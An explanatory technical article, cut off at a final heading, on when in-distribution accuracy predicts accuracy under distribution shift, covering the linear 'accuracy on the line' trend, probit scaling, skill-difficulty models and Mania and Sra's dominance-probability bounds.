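# When in-distribution accuracy stops predicting accuracy under distribution shift: the theoretical conditions

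## What is the linear trend, and what counts as its breakdown?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, which is the share of test examples it labels correctly. The test examples typically come from the same source as the training examples, but the data in use are often different, such as photographs from a new camera, tissue slides from another hospital, or satellite images from a later year. Researchers call this a distribution shift, and most shifts lower accuracy.

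When the accuracies of many classifiers on the original data are plotted against their accuracies on shifted data, the points often lie close to a straight line, so the first accuracy predicts the second. This pattern is called the linear trend, or "accuracy on the line". It holds for many shifts and fails for others, and theorists have offered several explanations, each with its own conditions under which the trend should break down.

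### Two accuracies and a stretched axis

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on fresh test examples from the same distribution as the task's training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different, named distribution, so a classifier has one ID accuracy but a separate OOD accuracy for each shift. In the scatter plot, each model is a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. The diagonal marks equal ID and OOD accuracy, so models below it lose accuracy under the shift. The plotted models form the model collection.

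Most of the literature stretches both axes before fitting a line. Accuracy must lie between 0 and 100%, so a straight line with any slope other than 1 leaves the plot or misses a corner. The usual remedy is the probit, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function Φ of the standard normal curve. For example, the image network ResNet-152 correctly labels 78.3% of the original test images of ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs. The probit of 78.3% is about 0.782, because 78.3% of the area under the normal curve lies to the left of that point. On a newer ImageNet test set, the same network reaches 67.0%, which converts to 0.440. Its accuracy drops by 11.3 percentage points, or 0.34 on the probit scale.

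An accuracy of 50% converts to zero, and lower accuracies convert to negative numbers. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so the step from 98% to 99% covers about 0.27 units, while the step from 50% to 51% covers only about 0.025. Some papers use the logit, a similar transformation, instead.

### The reproduced test sets

Researchers found the linear trend while studying overfitting. By 2018, image classifiers had been tuned against the same few test sets for years, so their high scores might have reflected adaptation to those particular images. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, and found accuracies 4 to 10 points lower. Their larger follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), added ImageNet. The team returned to the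 original image sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and drew 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The new sets are now known as CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2.

Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Had overfitting caused the drop, one would expect the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, to gain on the old test set and hardly at all on the new one, so that the plot levelled off to the right. It did not. On the unstretched axes the fitted lines were

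new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7% (CIFAR-10)

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2% (ImageNet)

and the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, an early deep network, ranked 64th on both ImageNet test sets. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting was an unlikely explanation, though they could not exclude a form of it that costs every model about the same.

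They also took the slopes above 1 to mean that more accurate models are more robust, but that interpretation depends on the axes. In their CIFAR-10 results, the accuracy of a classifier built on random features falls from 85.6% to 73.1%, a loss of 12.5 points, while that of the best network falls from 98.4% to 95.5%, a loss of 2.9 points. In probits, the first model falls from 1.06 to 0.62 and the second from 2.14 to 1.70, a loss of about 0.45 each time. The slope between these two models is therefore 1.75 on the raw axes and almost exactly 1 on the probit axes.

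### How far the trend extends

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found linear trends beyond the reproductions of two benchmarks, including for a shift to photographs of household objects in unusual settings. They defined a model's effective robustness as its actual OOD accuracy minus β(x), the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy x. A model on the line has zero effective robustness, however accurate it is. Most techniques intended to make models robust produced effective robustness close to zero on the natural shifts between datasets.

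Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) conducted the broadest survey, *Accuracy on the Line*. For each pair of distributions, they trained many models on the first, tested each model on both, and plotted the results. The experiments covered more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. The table shows some of their fits. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy, after the probit transformation, that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means every point lies on the line.

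| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another reproduction | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from another image source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered objects, pose estimation) | altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
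| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (wildlife photographs) | new camera locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | new camera locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues also varied model size, regularisation, when training stopped, and the amount of training data one at a time, using as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Each change moved models along the CIFAR-10.2 line (R² 0.99). This is stronger evidence for the linear trend than a correlation between finished models, since a model trained on a hundredth of the data has learned much less and still falls on the line.

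The survey covers only image tasks and models from 2021 or earlier. Miller and colleagues also set no threshold for calling a trend "precise", and their table of precise trends includes the wildlife fit of 0.536.

The evidence for later models is patchier. No one seems to have refit the ImageNetV2 line on classifiers from 2025 or 2026, but two papers from 2025 report that the pattern persists on current benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) observe that gains in ID accuracy still generally raise OOD accuracy on popular benchmarks, and they blame the choice of shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find the same strong correlation across models but identify coherent subsets of the OOD examples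 on which it fails.

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on generated images with 14 shifts, such as snow or a painted style, at five levels of severity. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had higher ID accuracy than the transformer DeiT3 but was less robust, and for some shifts the ranking of models changed with severity. These rankings compare how much accuracy each model loses, and two models on the same line can lose different amounts. The result is therefore compatible with a linear trend but does not establish one.

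The effective robustness of CLIP models, which learn from images with captions, seems to depend a good deal on their training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that training on different parts of the web data changed this robustness on sketches and artistic renditions but barely changed it on natural photographs.

### Why the older theory predicts no line

Theorists had studied distribution shift long before anyone drew these plots, and their results take the form of a cap on the damage. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every classifier h

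OOD error(h) ≤ ID error(h) + d₁ + disagreement.

Here d₁ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, and the last term measures how far the correct labelling rules of the two distributions differ. Because d₁ is very strict and generally can't be estimated reliably from finite samples, a second theorem replaces it with a distance that considers only events of the form "classifiers h and h′ disagree on this input", where h and h′ come from a fixed class. This distance can be estimated from unlabelled data. The second theorem also contains a term λ, the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the class achieves on the two distributions. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both, and the bound guarantees little. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour et al., 2009) extended the approach with a distance that suits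 more general loss functions.

In all of these bounds, the terms after the ID error are the same for every classifier in the class, so they cap OOD error at a fixed amount above ID error. Miller and colleagues summarise the family in a two-sided form, |ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d. On ImageNetV2, d must be at least 14 points, because some models lose that much accuracy. A model scoring 75% ID and 72% OOD and another scoring 83% ID and 69% OOD would both satisfy this bound, with gaps of 3 and 14 points, although the model that is better in-distribution is worse after the shift. A bound this loose is therefore consistent with OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rises, or with no relationship between them.

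Bounds of this kind make OOD accuracy predictable only when d is tiny and the two accuracies nearly coincide. In the experiments, OOD accuracy is predictable even when it is far from in-distribution accuracy. These results are consistent with the bounds, which have to cover every classifier in the class, including many that no training procedure would produce. Deriving a linear trend requires further assumptions about the data or the models, such as the Gaussian data for which Miller and colleagues prove a nearly linear relation.

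### What counts as a breakdown

A large drop in accuracy does not by itself mean the linear trend has broken down, because ID accuracy can still predict accuracy under the shift. Recht and colleagues made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate images, which differed in how often crowd workers had selected an image as an example of its class. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set whose selection rates matched the original test set, and by 3.2 points on the set with a minimum rate of 70%. It rose by 2.1 points on the set of the most frequently selected images. For all three sets, a line fit the relationship between original and new accuracy well.

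A shift can also change the slope of the line without weakening the correlation. If the slope halves but the points stay close to the line, ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy as well as before, although each gain in ID accuracy comes with a smaller gain in OOD accuracy. Correlation is lost when the points spread out around the line. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% on a new hospital. Sampling error causes some spread, up to about one percentage point either way on a test set of 10,000 images, so only scatter well beyond that counts as breakdown.

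In a flat trend, OOD accuracy does not change systematically as ID accuracy rises. R² is a poor instrument for recognising one. For a straight-line fit

R² = b²v / (b²v + s²),

where b is the slope, v the variance of the ID accuracies and s² the variance of the points around the line, all on the probit scale. Suppose the ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the points scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.05. A slope of 1 then gives an R² of 0.98, a slope of 0.1 gives 0.39, and a slope of zero gives zero. The points are equally close to the line in all three cases. An R² near zero may therefore mean that OOD accuracy is unpredictable, or that it is quite predictable because it is about the same for every model. One has to look at s as well.

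In a negative trend, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. The correlation can be as strong as on ImageNetV2 but with the opposite sign, so anyone who selects the model with the best ID accuracy gets a bad one for the shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data together with uninformative input features can be enough to produce a negative trend.

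The relation can also be regular but not linear. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ImageNet accuracy than that network scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that point each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. The plot therefore bends sharply near the ResNet-50's accuracy, and a single straight line would fit it badly and make a clear pattern look like noise.

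Finally, separate groups of models can follow separate lines. In the wildlife data, models pretrained on ImageNet lie on a different line from models trained from scratch. If two such groups are plotted together, the points may look scattered, or may even show a negative trend if the group with the higher ID accuracies has the lower line, although each group may still fit its own line closely.

The trend therefore depends on both the shift and the collection of models, and changing either can create or destroy it. The models need not differ in architecture. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tabular data, plots models with different training settings. The range of ID accuracies also matters. In the example above, with a slope of 1 and scatter of 0.05, reducing the standard deviation of the models' ID accuracies from 0.4 to 0.05 lowers R² from 0.98 to 0.5, even though the shift and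 the line stay the same. The knee on ImageNet-A also depends on which models are plotted. A plot of only models weaker than ResNet-50 would show a flat trend near chance, and a plot of only stronger models would show a steep rise.

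## What breaks the trend if models differ only in skill and examples only in difficulty?

One way to explain the linear trend is to treat a test set as an exam. The examples are questions of varying difficulty, the models are students of varying skill, and a distribution shift changes the mix of questions. Recht and colleagues proposed two theoretical models of this kind alongside their reproduced test sets. In both, the trend is a straight line and cannot be negative.

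### Easy and hard examples

The earlier model, from 2018, divides the examples into easy and hard. A classifier with error rate e on the easy examples has error rate κe on the hard ones, and the factor κ is the same for every classifier. If a share p of the original test set is hard, and a share q of the new one, then

ID error = e(1 − p + κp)

OOD error = e(1 − q + κq)

Dividing the second by the first removes e, so OOD error is r times ID error, with r = (1 − q + κq)/(1 − p + κp). In terms of accuracy,

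OOD accuracy = 1 − r(1 − ID accuracy),

which is a straight line with slope r on the raw axes. With κ = 5, for example, raising the share of hard examples from 10% to 30% gives r ≈ 1.57. A classifier with 10% ID error then has 15.7% OOD error, and one with 5% has 7.9%.

Since r is positive for any mix, the line always rises. It must also pass through the point where both accuracies are 100%, because the shift multiplies every classifier's error by the same factor. The 2018 measurements don't show a constant factor. Error rates grew by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 for simpler networks such as AlexNet and VGG, but threefold for some of the more accurate ones. Recht and colleagues offered the mixture only to illustrate how a line could arise.

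### A normal distribution of difficulty

Recht and colleagues (2019) gave every example a difficulty t and every model a skill s. The model classifies the example correctly with probability Φ(s − t), which is 50% when skill equals difficulty and 84% when skill is one unit higher. The Rasch model, used in educational testing, is similar but applies a logistic curve to the difference between ability and difficulty (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025).

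Suppose difficulty in the original test set follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. To find a model's accuracy, read Φ(s − t) as the probability that a standard normal variable Z, independent of t, is at most s − t. The model is then right whenever Z + t ≤ s. The sum Z + t is itself normal, with mean m and variance 1 + v, so

accuracy = Φ((s − m)/√(1 + v)).

The probit transformation removes Φ. Let x and y be a model's ID and OOD accuracies in probits, and let m′ and v′ be the mean and variance of difficulty after the shift. Then

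x = (s − m)/√(1 + v) and y = (s − m′)/√(1 + v′).

Solving the first equation for s and substituting it into the second gives

y = [√(1 + v)/√(1 + v′)] · x + (m − m′)/√(1 + v′).

Skill no longer appears in the equation, so every model lies on this line. The slope depends only on the two variances. If the new examples are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, the slope is 1 and every model loses the same number of probits, which is roughly what happened on the new CIFAR-10 test set. If difficulty becomes more varied, the slope falls below 1.

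If m = 0 and v = 1 before the shift, and m′ = 0.5 and v′ = 9 after it, the slope is √2/√10 ≈ 0.45 and the intercept is −0.5/√10 ≈ −0.16.

| Skill | ID probit | ID accuracy | OOD probit | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 76% | 0.16 | 56% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 92% | 0.47 | 68% |

A good fit only weakly supports this model. The means and variances are free parameters, so the model can fit any rising straight line, and it can't predict the slope or intercept until someone measures difficulty separately. Recht and colleagues themselves wrote that it "should not be seen as the true explanation".

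The straight line on probit axes is also weaker evidence for normal distributions than it looks. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, refitted the ImageNetV2 results with a probit line and obtained an R² of 0.998. Two joined straight segments on the raw axes, which require no assumption about normal distributions, gave 0.997.

### What a single skill rules out

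The result that trends can't be negative doesn't depend on the normal distribution either. Let g(s, z) be the probability that a model of skill s is right on example z, and assume only that, for every example, g never falls as s rises. A model's accuracy on a distribution is the average of g(s, z) over the examples in it. When skill rises, no term in the average falls, so neither ID nor OOD accuracy can fall.

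Suppose model B has higher ID accuracy than model A. B must also have higher skill, since otherwise its ID accuracy could be at most equal to A's. B's OOD accuracy is therefore at least as high as A's. This holds for any two models with different ID accuracy, so no shift in the mix of examples can produce a negative trend.

Scatter is also impossible if ID accuracy rises strictly with skill. Each ID accuracy then corresponds to one skill level, and each skill level to one OOD accuracy, so all the models lie on a single curve, apart from sampling error. Models that differ only in a single skill therefore can't produce the wide scatter on the Camelyon17 tissue images or the separate lines for pretrained and other models on the wildlife photographs.

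The trend can get arbitrarily close to flat but never exactly flat. In the Gaussian model, the slope approaches zero as v′ grows. With m′ = 0.5 and v′ = 9,999, skills 1 and 2 give OOD accuracies of 50.2% and 50.6%, because almost every example is either far too easy or far too hard for the difference in skill to matter. Raw accuracies can also be close together when the examples are all very hard. With m′ = 6 and v′ = 1, the same two skills give accuracies of 0.02% and 0.23%, although the probit slope is still 1.

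Bends in the trend are easy to produce. Suppose ID difficulty is normal with mean 2 and variance 9, while half the OOD examples have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 8.

| Skill | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 49% |
| 5 | 83% | 50% |
| 8 | 97% | 75% |

Between skills 2 and 5, the models can already do the easy half but not the hard half, so a gain of 33 points in-distribution raises accuracy after the shift by only about one point. Mania and Sra give a simpler case, in which three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and OOD accuracies of 50%, 90% and 90%, and each model correctly classifies every example that a weaker one does. The sharp bend on ImageNet-A is also compatible with a single skill, because choosing images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified removes most of the images that weaker models can classify correctly.

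### Images that better models get wrong

In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption behind the proof on individual images. They trained the same architecture repeatedly, saved it at many stages of training, and, for each image, plotted the share of runs that classified it correctly against overall test accuracy. They prove that under the skill–difficulty model, each curve must rise and every model must rank the images in the same order of difficulty.

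Many curves rose, but a noticeable fraction fell over part of the range. In one photograph of a Dalmatian with a football, only the more accurate networks recognised the ball, which made them less likely to choose the correct label. Some of the other falling curves came from ambiguous or wrong labels, so they are weak evidence about skill.

To exclude such cases, Kaplun and colleagues took images from CINIC-10 and kept only those that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had classified correctly. From these they picked the 100 images per class on which ResNet-18 accuracy fell most during training. On these 1,000 images, called CIFAR-10-Neg, accuracy drops by about 20 points as CIFAR-10 accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

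The images were selected for this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often a negative trend arises naturally. But DenseNet-121, which played no part in the selection, shows the same decline, so the trend is not just an accident of the ResNet-18 runs. Accuracy on CINIC-10 as a whole still follows a very precise linear trend, so a nearly perfect line in the averages can hide many images on which accuracy falls as models improve.

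Pretraining removed most of the falling curves and restored a positive trend on CIFAR-10-Neg. The CLIP result is partly circular because a CLIP model had filtered the images, but ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

### Two skills

A second skill is enough to allow a reversal. Let the probability of a correct answer be Φ(as₁ + bs₂ − t), where s₁ and s₂ are a model's skills and the nonnegative weights a and b measure how much an example draws on each. This is a version of multidimensional item response theory. *Position* (2025), which argues for basing AI evaluation on an explicit theory of capability, gives the general form with any number of abilities.

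Suppose the shift changes the weights from 1 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 1, and raises the mean difficulty from 0 to 1. The variance of difficulty is 1 in both distributions.

| Model | s₁ | s₂ | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 84% | 80% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 94% | 61% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 96% | 84% |

Neither skill lowers accuracy, yet B is more accurate than A in-distribution and much less accurate after the shift. All models whose skills add up to 3 lie exactly on a line with slope −1 on the probit axes. If the models had gained both skills together, as from A or B to C, the trend would have been positive.

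The trend therefore reverses only if the shift changes the relative weight of the skills and models that are better at one skill tend to be worse at the other. If the skills had the same relative weight in both distributions, they would act as a single skill. With these weights, and with both skills varying equally across the models, the trend is negative only when the correlation between the skills is below about −0.38. When the skills are uncorrelated, the trend is positive but badly scattered, with an R² of about 0.15. A correlation of 0.9 raises R² to 0.91, so a tight line may mean that models have several skills that usually improve together.

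The same reversal can arise, without reference to skills, if different examples are hard for different models. Suppose one model scores 90% on daytime photographs and 60% on nighttime ones, while another scores 70% and 80%. The first is more accurate on a set with 80% daytime photographs (84% to 72%) but less accurate on a set with 80% nighttime photographs (66% to 78%).

A reversal requires examples on which the model with the higher ID accuracy is more likely to fail. It isn't enough for the order of difficulty to differ between models. Kaplun and colleagues found images that are harder than average for weak models and easier than average for strong ones. Such images break the common order, but the proof still applies as long as accuracy on each of them rises with skill.

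Recent work on how many skills models have is mostly about language models, and it compares different tasks rather than shifted versions of one task. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one dominant general dimension in the scores and a smaller second one. If models differed in only one skill, their rankings would agree perfectly except for measurement error, so 0.73 suggests a large shared component plus some other variation.

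Papers disagree about how much a single ability leaves unexplained. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that one ability may be adequate for language models, because they all learn by predicting internet text. But *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fits four abilities that grow at different rates, and *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports two distinct abilities within planning alone. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out that methods that assume a single ability can't detect whether MMLU mixes several.

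Models can have several distinct abilities without a trade-off between them. The closest evidence for a trade-off is in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which extracts eight skills and finds that models strong on one group of tasks, such as factual precision, are often weaker on another, such as matching a style.

### Is difficulty a property of the example?

Explaining models' errors by an image's difficulty is circular if the image counts as hard because models get it wrong. This doesn't affect the proof about negative trends, which never uses a measure of difficulty, or the evidence from CIFAR-10-Neg against a single skill. It is a stronger objection to the Gaussian model, which attributes the slope and intercept to a distribution that nobody has observed directly.

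Recht and colleagues had one measure that does not depend on classifiers, the crowd workers' selection frequency. Their three new ImageNet test sets had average selection frequencies of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93, and model accuracy rose with the average. But models did much better on the original test set, which averaged only 0.71, than on the new set at 0.73. Selection frequency therefore captures part of what makes an image hard for a classifier but does not explain the accuracy gap between the original and new test sets. In a small test on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for the models as on the original images.

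People can nevertheless tell which images are hard for classifiers. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared eleven very different ImageNet models and found that 46.0% of the validation images were "trivial", meaning that virtually every model got them right, and 11.5% were "impossible". They then showed people pairs of images, one of each kind. Without seeing any model's answers, participants picked the easier image 81.4% of the time. The test was easy because the pairs were extreme, and it doesn't show whether people could rank the images in between.

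The split into trivial and impossible images can arise from a wide normal distribution of difficulty as well as from an easy/hard mixture. Among thirteen variants of ResNet-18 with an average accuracy of 69%, Meding and colleagues found that all thirteen were right on 48.2% of images and all were wrong on 14.3%. The Gaussian model reproduces both shares if the variants have the same skill, 1.53 above the mean difficulty, difficulty has a variance of 8.7, and the variants err independently on images of equal difficulty. It also gives the average accuracy of 69%, which was not used to choose the skill and variance.

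The evidence for a common scale of difficulty is weaker for images of middling difficulty. When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, agreement between models beyond chance fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. This could happen because models share a difficulty scale but make independent errors, or because difficulty differs from model to model. *Are All Training Examples Created Equal?* (2018) favours the second explanation. It compared a linear classifier, a small convolutional network and a VGG network on CIFAR-10, using the size of the training gradient as a sign of difficulty, and found that the hardest images were partly specific to each model.

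Difficulty may instead depend on both the example and the data a model has learned from. Kaplun and colleagues show this for Gaussian processes, which predict a label by weighting training examples according to their similarity to the input. The uncertainty at a test point depends on its distance to the training set, so difficulty can be calculated without test results, and different training data would rank the same examples differently. Their experiments with neural networks are consistent with this. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 have similar accuracy curves on individual images when both are trained from scratch, and pretraining either network changes its curves far more than switching architectures does.

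## What breaks the trend if models make similar errors?

A second explanation of the linear trend is based on which examples each model gets right, rather than on skill and difficulty. Mania and Sra noticed that an accurate model usually gets right nearly everything that a less accurate one does. They proved that if this holds, and the shift does not change the frequency of certain groups of examples too much, the models' accuracies must lie close to a line. If either condition fails, the models can scatter or change rank.

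### Dominance probability

For two models with different in-distribution accuracies, the dominance probability is the probability that the less accurate model is right and the more accurate one is wrong on the same example. If models with 60% and 80% accuracy made their errors independently, it would be 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. It would be zero if the more accurate model were right on every example the less accurate one got right. A collection of models is called ordered if every pair has a dominance probability of zero.

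Earlier work had measured similarity instead, the probability that two models are both right or both wrong. On ImageNet it was about 0.25 higher than independent errors would give. The two quantities are related by

similarity = 1 − (difference in accuracy) − 2 × dominance probability.

Mania and Sra preferred the dominance probability because a given similarity can be high for one pair of accuracies and low for another.

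Across all pairs of 66 ImageNet models, whose accuracies range from 21% to 83%, the dominance probability was always below 0.09, and it was below 0.05 for 76% of pairs. It also fell as the difference in accuracy between the two models grew. If errors were independent, two models with accuracies of 70% and 75% would have a dominance probability of 0.175.

### How close the two distributions must be

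The second condition concerns three models at a time. Each example belongs to one of eight groups, depending on which of the three models get it right. The examples that all three get right and those that all three get wrong don't matter here. If the share of either group changes, the three points in the plot move up or down together and stay as close to a line as before.

For each of the other six groups, let p be its share of the original distribution and q its share of the shifted one. The two distributions are (δ₁, δ₂, ν₁, ν₂)-close if, for every group and every choice of three models,

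(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂.

The δs limit proportional changes, and the νs allow small absolute ones. Only these groups matter, so two distributions can be close in this sense even when they are far apart under d₁, the distance used in the older bounds.

With 66 models there are 274,560 groups to check. Mania and Sra found that ImageNet and ImageNetV2 are (0.31, 0.38, 0.005, 0.008)-close, so a group that makes up 10% of ImageNet makes up between 6.4% and 14.6% of ImageNetV2. For 95% of the groups, the constants (0, 0.25, 0.005, 0.005) are enough, which narrows the range to 9.5% to 13%.

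### Why the points then lie near a line

Suppose three ordered models are numbered 1, 2 and 3 from lowest to highest ID accuracy. The share of examples that only models 2 and 3 get right is p₂₃, the share that only model 3 gets right is p₃, and so on. Because the models are ordered, model 2 is more accurate than model 1 by exactly g = p₂₃, and model 3 is more accurate than model 2 by exactly h = p₃.

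Suppose the models remain ordered after the shift. The gaps are then q₂₃ and q₃, so the slope is q₂₃/p₂₃ from point 1 to point 2 and q₃/p₃ from point 2 to point 3. The points lie on a straight line if these ratios are equal. Closeness keeps both ratios between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂, apart from the ν terms, which limits how much the line can bend.

The order need not survive the shift exactly. Groups that were empty, such as the examples that only model 1 gets right, can grow to a share of at most ν₂. The vertical distance from point 2 to the line through points 1 and 3 is the absolute value of

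(g·q₃ − h·q₂₃)/(g + h) + h·q₁/(g + h) − g·q₁₂/(g + h) + q₁₃ − q₂.

The fraction at the front is largest when q₃ takes its highest allowed value and q₂₃ its lowest. It is then at most (δ₁ + δ₂)gh/(g + h) plus the larger of ν₁ and ν₂, and the opposite case gives the same limit. The other four terms involve only the groups that were empty. Two of them are positive and two negative, so at worst one pair contributes in full while the other is zero. Adding these up gives Proposition 1:

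distance ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂)·gh/(g + h) + max(ν₁, ν₂) + [1 + max(g, h)/(g + h)]·ν₂.

With the ImageNet constants and in-distribution accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the limit is 5.5 percentage points. Moving the line halfway towards the middle model leaves all three models within 2.7 percentage points of the line.

A corollary extends the result to a whole ordered collection. Some line passes within

(25/64)·(range of ID accuracies)·(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 + 3·max(ν₁, ν₂)

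of every model. For a range from 21% to 83%, that comes to 10.8 points, while the worst-fitting ImageNet model is in fact only 4.4 points from a straight line on the raw axes. If the constants that cover 95% of the groups covered all of them, the limit would be 4.5 points. The theorem therefore explains why there is some kind of line, but the measured constants don't explain why it is so good.

Real models are also only approximately ordered. Mania and Sra have no formula for that case, so they searched a grid of possible probabilities numerically. With a dominance probability of up to 0.05, the limit in the three-model example rises from 5.5 to 8.4 points, and moving the line halves it to 4.2. With the tighter constants, their lower limits on ImageNetV2 accuracy closely follow the curve from a probit fit. Mania and Sra suggest that the excellent probit fit might be a lucky consequence of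 models being near those limits.

The CIFAR-10 result is weaker. Among 30 models, all dominance probabilities were below 0.08 and most were at most 0.04, so the models are about as similar as on ImageNet. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 are only (0, 1.7, 0.005, 0.02)-close. For models at 90%, 94% and 98%, Proposition 1 allows a distance of 8.4 points, which is more than the 8-point spread of their ID accuracies. δ₂ has to be as large as 1.7 only for groups with an ID share of at most 3%. For larger groups, δ₂ = 0.8 and ν₂ = 0.01 would be enough. But rare groups matter a lot here, because accurate CIFAR-10 models differ on few examples.

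### Neither condition is enough alone

Three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% in-distribution (ID) and 50%, 90% and 90% after the shift. They are ordered both before and after the shift, meaning that each model gets right every example the previous one does. In-distribution, only models 2 and 3 are right on 10% of examples, and only model 3 is right on another 10%. After the shift, the first group makes up 40% of examples and the second disappears. The slope is therefore 4 between the first two models and zero between the last two, and the middle model lies 20 points above the line through the others. Similar errors do not limit such a bend, but because the models remain ordered, accuracy after the shift cannot fall as ID accuracy rises.

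The trend can fail more badly when models' errors are independent. In the other counterexample, which shows this, Mania and Sra start with the same three accuracies and choose a shift that stays within the ImageNet constants.

| Models that are right | Share before shift | Share after shift |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.084 | 0.053 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.144 | 0.200 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.224 | 0.150 |
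| only 1 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| only 2 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| only 3 | 0.096 | 0.140 |

Adding the rows for each model gives OOD accuracies of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. Model 2 has become less accurate than model 1 and is now 16.3 points below the line through the other two models. Except for the group that all three models get right, every group that model 2 gets right has shrunk almost as far as the constants allow. The shift could have such a large effect because the groups were large to begin with. Before the shift, model 1 was right and model 2 wrong on 18% of examples, twice the highest value among the ImageNet models.

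### When can two models swap places?

Mania and Sra prove nothing about rankings, but a limit follows from their inequality with a little arithmetic. Let g be the ID gap between two models and d their dominance probability. The better model is right and the weaker one wrong on a share g + d of the examples, and the reverse happens on a share d. Closeness applies to groups defined by three models, so bring in any third model. It splits each of these two shares into two groups, depending on whether the third model is right, and each ν therefore counts twice. After the shift, the better model's lead is at least

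(1 − δ₁)(g + d) − 2ν₁ − (1 + δ₂)d − 2ν₂.

This is positive, and the models keep their order, whenever

g > [2(ν₁ + ν₂) + (δ₁ + δ₂)d]/(1 − δ₁).

With the ImageNet constants, both δ₁ + δ₂ and 1 − δ₁ happen to equal 0.69, so the threshold is simply 0.038 + d.

| Dominance probability | Largest ID gap at which a swap is possible |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordered) | 3.8 points |
| 0.05 | 8.8 points |
| 0.09 | 12.8 points |
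| 0.18 (models 1 and 2 above) | 21.8 points |

Models 1 and 2 in the counterexample were 10 points apart, well inside the last threshold, and they did swap.

Among the 66 ImageNet models, those with similar in-distribution (ID) accuracy may swap ranks under the shift, but models more than 12.8 points apart cannot. A negative trend could therefore exist only within a narrow band of ID accuracy. A negative trend over 20 or 30 points would require models with much less similar errors, or a shift that changes the groups far more than ImageNetV2 did.

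The same calculation rules out very little on CIFAR-10. With the constants for that dataset, the threshold is 0.05 + 1.7d, or 11.8 points when the dominance probability d is 0.04. That is nearly the entire accuracy difference between the random-feature classifier and the best network in the results of Recht and colleagues, where the order of the models hardly changed.

### Sufficient conditions, measured afterwards

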